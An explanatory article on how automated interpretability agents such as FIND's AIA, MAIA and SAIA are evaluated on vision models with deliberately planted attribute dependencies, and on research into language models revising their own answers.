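# Testing automated interpretability agents on models with planted dependencies

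## What an interpretability agent is, and why it is tested on models with a known answer

An interpretability agent is an AI system, driven by a large language model, that designs and runs experiments on another neural network to explain it. It usually produces a short written statement of what the network responds to, such as a colour or a type of background. Interpretability is the study of what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Much of this work is slow and manual, and agents are an attempt to automate it. But an agent's statement can be wrong, and for an ordinary trained network nobody knows the correct answer to check it against. Researchers therefore build networks with a dependency they have chosen and test whether the agent finds it.

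A vase detector takes a picture and returns a high score if it finds a vase and a low score if it doesn't. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built one that gives its full score only to vases with flowers in them and a reduced score to empty vases. It is one of a set of 130 vision models with different built-in dependencies. They gave the detector to an agent, SAIA (the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent), and told it to find features that raise the score, or that lower it while a vase is still in the picture. The instructions mentioned vases but not flowers. SAIA reported that the detector relies on flowers, which is the dependency the researchers had built in. An engineer who looked only at average accuracy could easily miss this dependency, because the detector would be very accurate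 on a test set full of flower arrangements.

The subject model is the network under study. Attribute reliance means that its score for an object changes with some other attribute of the image, such as the object's colour, the room it stands in, or the age of the person holding it. A vase detector, for example, relies on flowers if it scores vases with flowers systematically higher than vases without them, when the two groups of pictures do not otherwise differ systematically. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. If every vase of flowers stands in a sunny kitchen and every empty one in a warehouse, the gap in scores could come from the room. An agent has to break up such pairings, either by editing one attribute of a single picture or by generating many pictures in which everything except the flowers varies freely. Both are causal interventions, in which the experimenter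 changes something and measures the effect.

Reliance in this sense is not always a fault. SAIA found that YOLOv8, an object detector that Li and colleagues tested as a driving system, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. How much this matters depends on where pedestrians will cross, and Li and colleagues leave that judgement to the model's users.

An agent's backbone is the language model that drives it. SAIA's backbone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes each experiment as Python code, takes in the resulting pictures and scores, and then either writes another experiment or states a conclusion. Separate image generators and editors produce the pictures, so an agent can fail because of its tools as well as its reasoning. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) reports that the descriptions from an earlier agent, MAIA, improved when DALL-E 3 replaced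 Stable Diffusion as its image generator.

Agents also differ in how much access they have to the subject model. An agent with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. SAIA has this kind of access to the vase detector, so it can submit a picture and read the score. White-box access adds the activations (the numbers that the network's units compute), the gradients or the weights. Whether access counts as black-box depends on what is treated as the subject. Rott Shaham and colleagues asked MAIA to describe single neurons inside vision models and called this a black-box task, since the agent saw each neuron's response to a picture but not how the network computed it. With the neuron as the subject, that response counts as an output, although the researchers needed access to the network's internals to read it.

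### From labelling neurons to running experiments

Before agents, automated interpretability mostly meant labelling neurons. A program ran a large collection of images through a vision network, kept those that activated a given neuron most strongly, and named what they had in common. Early systems took the name from a fixed vocabulary, while MILAN, a method from 2022, wrote its own phrase. All of these systems worked in a single pass and stopped once they had produced a description.

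A neuron is hard to label from its top images because they tend to share several features. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a neuron whose top images show people in formal attire, with close-ups of their chins and necks. Facial expressions, chins and neckties would all be reasonable labels. MAIA tested the candidates separately. In one experiment, it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the neuron's response increased. A one-pass labeller can make that comparison only if its collection already contains the right pair of pictures.

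Overlapping groups of researchers at MIT built agents that could make such comparisons, about one a year. In 2023, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced the Automated Interpretability Agent (AIA) in *FIND*. AIA was a language model that chose inputs to an unknown function, observed the outputs and revised its guess. Its best version failed to describe 48% of the functions in their benchmark adequately. In 2024, MAIA extended the approach to images, with GPT-4V as its backbone and tools for generating, editing and summarising pictures. In 2025, SAIA added a check on the agent's own conclusion, which it tests on fresh images and revises if the scores do not support it. Li and colleagues describe AIA as making a single pass over the input space, which seems to understate what it did. Schwettmann and colleagues report that the GPT-4 version interacted with a function about four times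 on average and updated its hypotheses along the way.

The approach has since spread beyond vision. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies it to features, a language model's internal representations that correspond to human concepts. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a team of agents that choose from 32 interpretability methods, and a separate agent that verifies the results.

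### Why an ordinary network has no answer key

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Training adjusts a very large number of weights to reduce errors on the data, without producing a record that, for example, flowers count as evidence for a vase. This makes an interpretability agent hard to grade. Gordon (2024) explains in *AI agents help explain other AI systems* that researchers have no ground-truth labels for the units of a real network and no correct descriptions of the computations it has learned.

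Researchers can compare the agent's description with one from a human expert, but the expert is also inferring from experiments. They can also check whether the description predicts the network's response to new inputs, which is how Rott Shaham and colleagues scored MAIA on real neurons. Many wrong descriptions will fail this test, but several different descriptions can pass it. For example, if flowers and dining tables always appear together in the test pictures, a detector that responds to flowers will look just like one that responds to dining tables. Nobody knows in advance which pairings the test pictures need to separate.

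Careful reverse-engineering by people runs into the same problem. Barez and colleagues recount the study of neural networks trained on group operations, such as composing rotations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered an alternative, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both analyses were incomplete. These were rigorous studies of simple tasks, and the researchers could inspect the networks' internals. Experts revised one another's work even under these favourable conditions, so agreement with an expert is an unreliable standard for an agent working on something larger.

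### Planting the answer

To plant a dependency, the makers of a test model choose one, in this case flowers for vases, and write it down as the ground truth before anyone studies the model. They then build the model to have that dependency. The agent receives the model without the written record, runs experiments and reports what it finds, and the makers compare its report with the record. If the two agree, the agent has recovered a known fact rather than merely produced a plausible description.

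This works only if the agent has no way to get the answer except by studying the model, which is hard to ensure. SAIA's instructions tell it to reveal the classifier's biases, list broad kinds to consider, such as settings, demographics and lighting, and give sample answers such as a preference for white dogs. They don't identify the particular dependency, but the agent knows there is one to find, which nobody could guarantee for an ordinary model. The backbone may also have seen the answer during training. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) raises this concern about well-known mechanisms in ordinary language models, where an agent may recall the published role of each part instead of deriving it from experiments.

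Some planted dependencies are also easy to guess, such as a vase detector's dependence on flowers. Li and colleagues included models with unusual associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men, to test whether SAIA could find a dependency that would be hard to guess from everyday images.

The record covers only what the makers added. The vase detector contains an ordinary pretrained object detector, which may have biases that nobody has written down. A report that doesn't match the record could therefore still be true of the model.

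Researchers were checking explanations against known answers before interpretability agents existed. Schwettmann and colleagues point to earlier benchmarks for saliency methods, which highlight the regions of an image that influenced a prediction. Those benchmarks scored the highlighted regions by how well they matched the true outlines of the objects in the image (ground-truth segmentations). But an outline shows where an object is, not what the network used to detect it. If a vase detector relied on flowers, a saliency map that correctly highlighted the flowers would score badly.

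Researchers have also planted spurious features through the training data. In the Spawrious dataset, each dog breed mostly appears against its own type of background, and the test images change the pairings. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and had MAIA select neurons that tracked the breed regardless of background. A simple classifier using the 22 selected neurons reached 83.7% accuracy on balanced test images, compared with 73.1% for the original model using all 512. This is good evidence that MAIA's choices were useful, but weaker evidence about what the original classifier relied on, because skewed data makes a dependency likely without guaranteeing it, and the network may have picked up some other cue. Li and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier evaluations that used label co-occurrence in datasets with known biases as a proxy for ground truth.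 Building the dependency into the model removes that uncertainty.

### Attributes, rules and components

For the vase detector, flowers are an input attribute, something in the picture that affects the output. To recover an attribute, the agent has to name it and say whether it raises or lowers the score.

A rule over several inputs is harder to find, because the agent must also work out how the conditions combine. Li and colleagues built ten models with such rules. Five require two attributes, like a bench detector that gives its full score only to wooden benches on a beach. The other five accept either attribute, so a wooden bench in a city park also gets the full score. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the five models that require both, but in only one of the five that accept either. Li and colleagues think the agent probably stops once it has found one attribute that works.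 The two kinds of bench detector give the same scores to benches with both attributes or neither, and differ only on benches with exactly one. An agent that never tests benches with exactly one attribute can name both attributes correctly and still get the rule wrong.

The role of an internal component is a different kind of target because it concerns what happens between input and output. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the main components are attention heads, which mostly move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. A circuit is a set of these components that together carry out a task. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, automated methods have become fairly efficient at locating circuits, but people still largely work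 out by hand what each component does. In a test with a planted circuit, the agent has to do this instead. The right answer might be that a certain head copies the previous word's identity to the current position, which an agent can't establish from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

An agent can be right about an attribute and have learned nothing about the mechanism. Barez and colleagues make this point about agents that work from behaviour alone, though they allow that these agents' explanations are valuable if they let people predict what the model will do on new inputs. For example, Li and colleagues assembled their vase detector from two separate networks, one that detects vases and one that checks for flowers, and a rule that cuts the score when the flowers are missing. A single network trained on florists' photographs might give much the same scores using features spread over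 many layers. "Relies on flowers" would be a correct report on both, but anyone who wanted to remove the dependency would need to know which of the two they had. They could fix the assembled detector by deleting the rule, whereas for the trained network they would need new training data or a search for the features responsible.

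## Building vision models that depend on a chosen attribute

The first tests of interpretability agents with planted answers used short programs rather than detectors. Schwettmann and colleagues released the FIND benchmark with their agent in 2023. It contains 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 functions on strings and 275 small language modules. Each is a Python script, and the agent can't see the code, which serves as the answer key.

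### Functions and synthetic neurons

A function that reverses a word is easy to grade, but it has little in common with a trained network. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore added complications that researchers had found in real networks. About 15% of the numeric functions combine two simpler ones, a similar share add random noise to every output, and a similar share return only noise over one interval. Some language modules have similar exceptions. For example, one returns the capital of any country outside Asia but "undefined" for countries in Asia. An agent that tried only France, Brazil and Kenya would miss the exception. Such oversights are one reason the best agent failed to describe almost half of the functions in FIND.

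For another 15% or so of the numeric functions, the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate the formula, using 10,000 points between −100 and 100. Agents may query any value from −128 to 128. Outside the training range the network is extrapolating, so its outputs can drift away from the formula that serves as the answer key.

The gap is wider in the language modules, which are instructions to Vicuna-13B, an open language model. In the module on plants and botany, Vicuna is instructed to answer 1 if a word is related to that subject and 0 if it isn't. The module's output is p₁ / (p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities Vicuna assigns to the answers 1 and 0. The record contains only the phrase "plants and botany", but the agent is studying how strongly Vicuna associates each word with that phrase.

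To measure how well the modules agree with people, Schwettmann and colleagues collected ten related words from people for each of 140 concepts and ran them through the modules. The mean output was 0.85, compared with 0.08 for words taken from other concepts' lists. Some modules did much worse. Words about hiking averaged 0.38 on the hiking module. The module for "the relationship of an element to its class" gave 0.89 to related words and 0.71 to unrelated ones, so an agent would see high scores for almost any word it tried. Vicuna has also learned associations that nobody asked for. They warn that it might associate mathematics more closely with men than with women, and an agent that found this would get no credit, because the association isn't in the record.

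Rott Shaham and colleagues applied the idea to images in 2024 to test MAIA on vision neurons with known behaviour. Like a real neuron examined through MAIA's tools, their synthetic neuron takes a picture and returns an activation value and a copy of the picture with the responsible region highlighted. It uses two pretrained models, Grounding DINO to find objects that match a text prompt and SAM to trace their outlines. To make a neuron for stripes, the researchers enter "stripes" as the prompt. Grounding DINO draws boxes around possible matches, and its confidence becomes the neuron's activation. It discards weak matches, with cut-offs of 0.3 for the box and 0.25 for the match with the text.

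The concepts come from a collection of 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for neurons in seven trained vision models, so the synthetic neurons respond to the kinds of things real neurons seem to respond to. The appendix lists 45 neurons that respond to a single concept, 24 that respond to either of two concepts, such as dogs or cars, and 19 that respond conditionally, such as to dogs only if the picture also contains a leash. These add up to 88, although the paper gives the total as 85.

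These simple rules have consequences that aren't in the written labels. For example, a "dog OR car" neuron returns the mean of the two confidences when both concepts are present. A picture with a dog at 0.9 and a car at 0.5 would therefore score 0.7, less than the dog would have scored alone. An agent that reported this would be describing the neuron correctly, even though the label doesn't mention it.

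Rott Shaham and colleagues checked by hand that Grounding DINO and SAM could consistently pick out every concept on the list. They acknowledge that this restricts the list to simple concepts. Some real neurons detect edges, or the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flowers share with bicycle tyres, and Grounding DINO can't find those from a text prompt. For the neurons they could build, human judges chose which of two descriptions was closer to the true label. The judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, the one-pass labeller, in 73% of comparisons, and to those of human experts in 53%. These percentages are relative, so they don't measure how many of MAIA's descriptions were correct.

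### An object detector, an attribute detector and a discount

A conditional neuron that responds to vases only when there are flowers in the picture has the same dependency that SAIA had to find in the vase detector. But the neuron's condition is all or nothing, whereas a biased detector may still recognise an empty vase with less confidence. Li and colleagues kept the two-part design and made the penalty for a missing attribute adjustable.

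A bus detector that relies on the colour red works like this:

1. Grounding DINO looks for a bus in the picture. If it doesn't find one, the model returns a low random score and stops.
2. If there is a bus, a second model checks the attribute. For colours, materials, settings and states this is SigLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, here "a red bus".
3. If the picture passes, the model returns Grounding DINO's score for the bus unchanged.
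4. If it fails, the model returns a reduced score. The setting α controls the size of the reduction.

For age and gender, the experiments replace SigLIP with FairFace, a classifier that estimates these attributes from a person's face. The software also includes RetinaFace, a face detector, which presumably finds the face for FairFace to classify.

The agent sees none of this machinery. Its instructions describe the subject as a classifier in the final layer of a deep neural network.

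Because of the low random score in step 1, the dependency can show only in images that contain the target object. An agent can't learn that a bird detector relies on beaches from a picture of an empty beach, because the model doesn't check for a beach when there is no bird. The agent has to keep the bird in the picture and change the surroundings. A trained network with the same bias might behave differently, since sand and water alone could raise its "bird" score.

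Building a model this way requires no training. Grounding DINO has 174 million parameters and SigLIP has 878 million, and together they need less than 3 GB of graphics memory. The whole experiment, including the image generator, therefore ran on a single consumer graphics card. The researchers can turn the red-bus model into a blue-bus model by changing a few words in the SigLIP prompt, and they could pair almost any object with any attribute that the two detectors can recognise. However, the dependency is in a wrapper around pretrained networks, not in learned weights.

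Because they write the rule themselves, they can also set its strength directly and run the same bus detector at several values.

### What α does to the score

The paper's two descriptions of α contradict each other. Li and colleagues call it a "multiplication factor" for the score when the attribute is missing, but they also write that a higher α means a stronger reliance. If the model multiplied the score by α, a higher α would leave more of the score intact, so the reliance would be weaker.

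Suppose Grounding DINO gives a bus a score of 0.80. If the bus is red, the model returns 0.80 whatever the value of α. The table shows what it returns for a bus of another colour.

| α | If the model multiplies by α | If the model multiplies by 1 − α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 |

The right-hand column fits the reported results much better. Li and colleagues ran the benchmark at α = 0.9, which they label "harsh", and at α = 0.5, which they label "softer". In the other column, a score of 0.80 falls only to 0.72 at α = 0.9, compared with 0.40 at α = 0.5. The "harsh" setting would then have the smaller effect, which would also be harder to detect. But explanations predicted the models' scores better at 0.9 than at 0.5.

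The results in an appendix on the strength of the dependency are also roughly what multiplying by 1 − α would produce, with one exception. The test models' classification accuracy drops by less than five percentage points up to α = 0.3, falls roughly in a straight line up to 0.5 and then collapses, with the colour models below 0.20 at around 0.7. Multiplied by 1 − α, a score of 0.80 falls below 0.3, the cut-off that Rott Shaham and colleagues used with the same object detector, once α passes 0.625. The exception is α = 1.0, which the appendix labels "no discount" and lists with high accuracy. This is probably a slip for α = 0, since the label belongs with the left-hand column and clashes with every other entry in the list.

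So the most likely rule is score × (1 − α). Li and colleagues don't write the formula down, so this is a reconstruction. The two readings give the same result at α = 0.5, so only the results at 0.9 depend on which one is right.

On this reading, setting α to 0 gives an ordinary bus detector, and setting it to 1 gives a detector of red buses that scores a blue bus 0. The conditional neurons in MAIA's test set correspond to α = 1. At α = 0.9, a blue bus scores about 0.08, which may be hard to distinguish from the low random score for a picture with no bus. The agent would have to look at the picture to know whether it contained a blue bus or no bus.

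At α = 0.5, Grounding DINO's scores can vary between benches by as much as the planted effect. For example, a detector that relies on wood might be shown a typical metal park bench, which Grounding DINO scores at 0.80, and an oddly shaped wooden one, which it scores at 0.45. The detector would return 0.40 for the metal bench and 0.45 for the wooden one, so an agent comparing the two pictures would see almost no effect of wood. At α = 0.9, the metal bench would drop to 0.08 and the effect would be obvious from the same pair. At α = 0.5, the agent needs either many pictures or pairs that differ only in the material.

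### The attributes

Li and colleagues count 18 types of dependency. Their appendix tables don't number the types, but the total is 18 if each gender, age group, colour, material and setting counts as one type and all the object states together count as one more.

| Attribute | Types | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | female, male | 40 | handbags with women |
| Age | young, old | 20 | glasses on older people |
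| Colour | red, green, blue, black, white | 25 | green kites |
| Material | wood, ceramic | 6 | ceramic bowls |
| Setting | kitchen, living room, office, wilderness, city, beach | 33 | dogs in an office |
| State | one mixed group | 7 | open umbrellas |

These add up to 131 models, one more than the 130 in the paper, and no pairing of object and attribute appears twice. A difference of one model would hardly change an average over the whole set. The appendix graph of accuracy against α also doesn't match the list. It includes a group for size, although none of the listed models depends on size, and has no group for material.

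Of the benchmark's 131 models, 60 depend on gender or age and only six on material. An agent's average score therefore largely reflects how well it detects demographic dependencies, and could hide complete failure on materials.

Most objects appear with several attributes, which makes the answers harder to guess. There are nine tie detectors, one for each of the five colours and one each for men, women, young people and old people. An agent told only that its subject detects ties has little reason to pick one of these over another before it runs an experiment. Answers in the state group are easier to guess, because aeroplanes, clocks and keyboards each appear only once in the benchmark, as flying aeroplanes, analogue clocks and keyboards that someone is typing on. A language model might well first guess "in flight" for an aeroplane detector.

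Thirty of the demographic models follow a stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by women. The other thirty, which Li and colleagues call counterfactual, reverse the stereotype. Each reversed model uses the same object as its counterpart, so object difficulty shouldn't explain a difference in results between the groups. An agent that relies on its backbone model's learned associations should do worse on the reversed models, and SAIA did do worse on them.

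The agent's tools also make the reversed models harder to interpret. Li and colleagues noticed that their image generator almost always drew a man when the prompt was "a person wearing a tie". If a tie detector prefers women, an agent using neutral prompts would keep getting low scores and might never see a picture that triggers the full response unless it thought to ask for a woman. A tie detector that prefers men creates a subtler problem, because nearly every picture gets a high score and the agent has nothing to compare it with.

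Li and colleagues describe the reversed pairings as rare in real-world data. That is plausible for men in dresses, but less so for women with laptops or men with books, which are also on the list. Some of the thirty are probably no more surprising to a language model than the stereotyped versions. The difference between the two groups may therefore understate how much an agent struggles with a truly unusual dependency.

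### Two attributes at once

The ten models with two attributes, which Li and colleagues built separately from the main set, use five pairings:

- red buses in a city
- ties on men in an office
- wooden benches on a beach
- vases with flowers in a home
- aprons on women in a kitchen

Each pair of attributes appears in two models, one that requires both attributes and one that accepts either. Only the test in step 2 changes, while the object detector and the discount stay the same.

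In most of these pairings, the two attributes often appear together in ordinary pictures. Vases with flowers are usually indoors, and stock photographs of men in ties are often set in offices. This makes the test harder, because only pictures with exactly one of the two attributes, such as an empty vase at home, can distinguish the rules. An agent that generates pictures of vases without specifying the flowers or the setting may get few of these. The bench is an exception because wooden benches are more common in parks than on beaches, so ordinary pictures should separate its two attributes more often.

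### How exact the answer key is

In FIND's language modules, MAIA's synthetic neurons and most of SAIA's test models, researchers describe the dependency in words and a pretrained model implements it. The same description serves as the answer key, so the key is slightly inaccurate if the pretrained model responds to something slightly different from what was described.

SAIA's results give a reason to expect this from SigLIP. Li and colleagues also ran the agent on CLIP, an earlier model that scores how well pictures match a text, and found that its score for "teacher" depends on the classroom. Generated pictures of teachers scored 0.22 on average with the classroom and 0.17 without it. The gap was smaller for real photographs, 0.25 compared with 0.23. SigLIP does the same kind of matching, so its score for "a wooden bench" could depend partly on grass and trees. The finished bench detector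 would then have that dependency too, even though nobody planted it.

This may have happened with the detector that accepts benches that are either wooden or on a beach. SAIA concluded that it responds more strongly to traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Li and colleagues count this as a miss and suggest that the agent picked up on traditional benches because they are often wooden. It is also possible that SigLIP detects wood more readily in a traditional park bench, or that Grounding DINO already gives such benches higher scores. In either case, SAIA's answer would describe the detector fairly well even though it matches the record poorly. Separating these explanations would require running the two detectors on pictures of wooden and metal benches of many shapes in many places.

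SigLIP also scores the image as a whole, so a grey bus beside a red telephone box might pass the test for "a red bus" because the image contains both the colour and the object. An agent that noticed this would have found a real property of the model, though a less useful one than the planted dependency.

FairFace needs a visible face to classify. With the apron detector built to score women higher, it has none if the apron is hanging on a hook or the woman wearing it has her back to the camera. By the rule as Li and colleagues state it, the picture then fails the test and the score drops. The detector therefore relies on visible faces as well as on gender, and all 60 demographic models would rely on visible faces too. In group pictures, the face that FairFace classifies may not belong to the person in the apron.

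The object detector also makes mistakes. In the appendix on α, accuracy without any discount is above 0.73 in every group, so the detector could be wrong on as many as a quarter of the pictures in the weakest group. When Grounding DINO misses a plainly visible bus, the model returns the low random score, and a red bus then looks to the agent like evidence that the model doesn't depend on red.

For the two earlier sets, Schwettmann and colleagues checked for errors of this sort by running words from people through Vicuna, and Rott Shaham and colleagues inspected the outlines for every concept. Li and colleagues report no comparable check of SigLIP or FairFace on their attributes. Instead, they use a less direct test: they write an ideal description of each planted dependency and measure how well it predicts the model's scores on new pictures. A perfect description would allow near-perfect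 predictions, at least when the dependency is strong. If a description falls short, the fault could lie with the attribute detector, the object detector or the image generator, and the test doesn't show which. Hand-labelling a few hundred pictures for each attribute would be an inexpensive way to find out.

The choice of detectors also limits which dependencies the benchmark can contain. SAIA's instructions suggest considering lighting, camera angle, scale and image quality, but none of the 131 listed models depends on any of these. Ordinary models can depend on such attributes. When Li and colleagues ran SAIA on YOLOv8, it reported that the model detects cyclists more confidently from behind or at a 45-degree angle. On real photographs, cyclists seen from these angles scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.03 for cyclists seen from other angles.

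## Running an agent that tests hypotheses and checks its own conclusion

SAIA uses the same procedure on models with planted dependencies as on ordinary detectors such as YOLOv8. It experiments until it reaches a conclusion, which Li and colleagues call the hypothesis-testing stage, and then tests that conclusion on new pictures, which they call the self-reflection stage. One pass through both stages is a round.

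### The two stages

Steps 1 to 4 make up the first stage and steps 5 to 8 the second.

1. The agent receives the subject model, the name of the object it detects, and instructions to find the model's biases.
2. It writes a Python script for a first experiment and waits for the pictures and scores.
3. It describes what the high-scoring pictures have in common and lists several hypotheses that could explain the scores.
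4. It writes more experiments to test every hypothesis on the list, and revises the list after each result. Once it is confident, it states its conclusion in one sentence.
5. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high and ten for pictures that should score low. All 20 pictures should contain the object, but only the first ten should have the attribute that the agent named.
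6. An image generator draws the pictures and the subject model scores them.
7. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, the run ends and SAIA returns its conclusion.
8. If they are too close, the agent receives the 20 pictures with their prompts and scores, along with ten real photographs that score highly. It writes a new list of hypotheses and goes back to experimenting. After ten rounds, SAIA returns whichever conclusion best matched the model's behaviour, usually the latest.

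The loop never uses the ground truth. The check in steps 5 to 7 is the self-evaluation, and the revision in step 8 is the self-reflection. Most runs stop after two to four rounds, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. A run that reaches the ten-round limit costs about $3, so studying all 130 test models would cost at most about $390.

Li and colleagues set the threshold in step 7 empirically and don't give its value. A single value would be stricter for some test models than for others. Li and colleagues' conference poster confirms that a missing attribute multiplies the score by 1 − α. A missing object gets a low random score between 0 and 0.1. Suppose the object detector gives every picture 0.80. A correct conclusion then separates the two groups by 0.72 at α = 0.9, but by only 0.40 at α = 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would reject every correct conclusion at α = 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would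 accept them, but at α = 0.9 it would also accept a conclusion that put the real attribute in only half of the "high" pictures, since the gap would still be 0.36.

### The agent's tools

SAIA has six actions, which it calls as Python functions.

| Action | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Query the model | The subject model's score for a picture |
| Fetch top-scoring images | The 15 pictures with the highest scores in ImageNet, a large photograph collection |
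| Generate images | New pictures that follow a written prompt |
| Edit images | A copy of a picture, changed according to a written instruction |
| Summarise images | A description of what several pictures have in common |
| Log results | Pictures, scores and notes in a notebook that stays available for the whole run |

One script can combine several of these. To study a vase detector, the agent might fetch the highest-scoring photograph, edit it in three ways, score all four versions and log them side by side. The agent needs the log because it sees only the results its script displays. Later scripts can reuse pictures from earlier ones, which the original MAIA didn't allow.

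The software also includes a function that describes pictures without access to the agent's hypotheses. An agent with a hypothesis about classrooms might mistake any room with a bookshelf for one, and a description from a model that hasn't been given the hypothesis helps guard against this.

The self-evaluation may have less of this protection. In their main text, Li and colleagues say that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also the agent's backbone, wrote the prompts, but in an appendix they name GPT-4o. If Claude wrote them, the check ran in a separate conversation but with the same learned associations. The main text and appendix also differ on whether Flux or DALL·E 3 generated the images.

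### From "educational settings" to "child interaction"

Li and colleagues trace one run on a teddy bear detector. After testing several hypotheses, SAIA concluded that the detector relies on the bear being in an educational setting. The prompt writer then described teddy bears in such settings and elsewhere, and the detector scored the resulting pictures.

The poster shows three scores from each group. Two of the pictures expected to score high scored 0.72 and 0.78, but the third scored 0.41, lower than all three pictures expected to score low (0.47, 0.47 and 0.44). SAIA reviewed the pictures and found that those of a child interacting with a bear scored highest. Educational scenes without people scored only moderately, and the setting made little difference for a bear on its own. SAIA therefore replaced "educational settings" with "child interaction" as its next hypothesis.

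The benchmark has four teddy bear detectors, which each rely on women, men, young people or old people. Li and colleagues don't say which one they traced, but "child interaction" fits the detector that relies on young people. That detector checks for a young face, which would explain the moderate scores for empty classrooms. The scores also suggest that α was closer to 0.5 than to 0.9, because at 0.9 a bear without the attribute could score at most 0.1.

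If this is the right detector, the new hypothesis is closer to the record but still slightly wrong, because the detector should respond even to a child who is only sitting near the bear. SAIA could test this by comparing a child hugging the bear with the same child looking away from it.

The published trace stops at the new hypothesis, but the poster shows a complete run for a suit detector. SAIA's first conclusion, "corporate settings", failed the self-evaluation, so SAIA tested camera angles and the wearer's gender, then concluded that the detector relies on a man wearing the suit. This time the two groups of pictures on the poster had clearly different scores, with 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72 in the high group and 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17 in the low group. SAIA accepted the conclusion, which matches a detector in the benchmark.

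### Why an edited picture is stronger evidence

SAIA might have ruled out "educational settings" earlier by editing a single picture of a child and a teddy bear in a classroom. It could have replaced the classroom with a garden to see whether the score changed, then restored the classroom and replaced the child with a cushion.

The scoring rule shows why this works better than comparing two unrelated pictures. Let d(x) be the object detector's own score for the bear in picture x. A picture x with the planted attribute scores d(x), and another picture y without it scores (1 − α) × d(y). The difference between them is

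d(x) − (1 − α) × d(y) = [d(x) − d(y)] + α × d(y).

The bracketed term comes from everything else that differs between the pictures, such as the bear's size or how much of it is visible, and the last term is the planted effect. If y is an edited copy of x with the same bear in the same position, the bracketed term is close to zero and nearly all of the difference comes from the attribute. The same reasoning applies to a trained network, although there is no formula to write down.

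The bracket averages out over many different pictures, as long as everything else varies independently of the attribute. But image generators tend to draw certain things together. If a generator usually draws children in classrooms, averaging over a hundred of its classrooms would still measure the combined effect of classrooms and children, only very precisely.

The self-evaluation can have this problem because it compares different pictures. If all ten pictures of bears in educational settings had included a child, the wrong conclusion would probably have passed. Li and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the prompt writer to test one possible bias per picture, and they intend the other details to vary within each group. But the prompt writer can only vary details it identifies, so the check is most useful when some of the 20 pictures happen to expose the error.

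A single edited pair of images shows the effect in only one picture, and the dependency might not hold in others. The editor may also change more than the agent asked for, such as the light on the bear when it replaces the background. Under the tool's instructions, the agent should avoid words like "remove" and ask for replacements instead. An agent studying the vase detector would therefore have to replace the flowers with something else, such as dry branches, which could also affect the score.

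Li and colleagues tested how well SAIA handles failures of its image generator. In half of the calls, they replaced the agent's prompt with an empty one, so the generator produced an unrelated image. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and either ignored the bad images or changed its approach. When the generator doesn't follow a prompt, SAIA often edits a real photograph instead.

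Subtler faults are harder to notice because the pictures look normal. Li and colleagues ran a second test on a tie detector that relies on the wearer being a man. They changed "a person" in the agent's prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in fixed proportions, from all women to all men. SAIA found the dependency at every proportion, but needed more rounds when the image generator produced mostly men.

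### Revising with and without outside feedback

Language models were already revising their own answers before SAIA. In Self-Refine (2023), a model comments on its answer and rewrites it over several passes, using only its own feedback, which *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) calls intrinsic feedback. Reflexion (2023) is for agents that attempt a task repeatedly. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection, stores it in memory and uses it in the next attempt, as *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) describes.

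Whether revision helps an agent can depend on how it learns that it failed. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that Reflexion's reported gains on reasoning questions depended on using the correct answers to tell the agent when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to judge its own answers, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

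Huang and colleagues traced part of Self-Refine's advantage to a weak initial prompt. On a writing task, the revision prompt explained the requirements more fully than the initial prompt did. When they moved this information into the initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Newer studies give a more mixed picture. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models. Unaided revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points on the mathematics problems, even though it also spoiled 19.1% of the answers it had got right. Zhang expresses the overall effect as

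change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H,

where A is the initial accuracy, R is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. A model that starts at 90%, repairs 40% of its errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers ends up slightly worse than it began.

Unaided revision works best when the model can check an answer from the question alone. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles that required assigning true or false to each variable so that a formula held. Solutions to these puzzles are easier to check than to find, and a second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%. On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, its score went from 35.0% to 34.5%.

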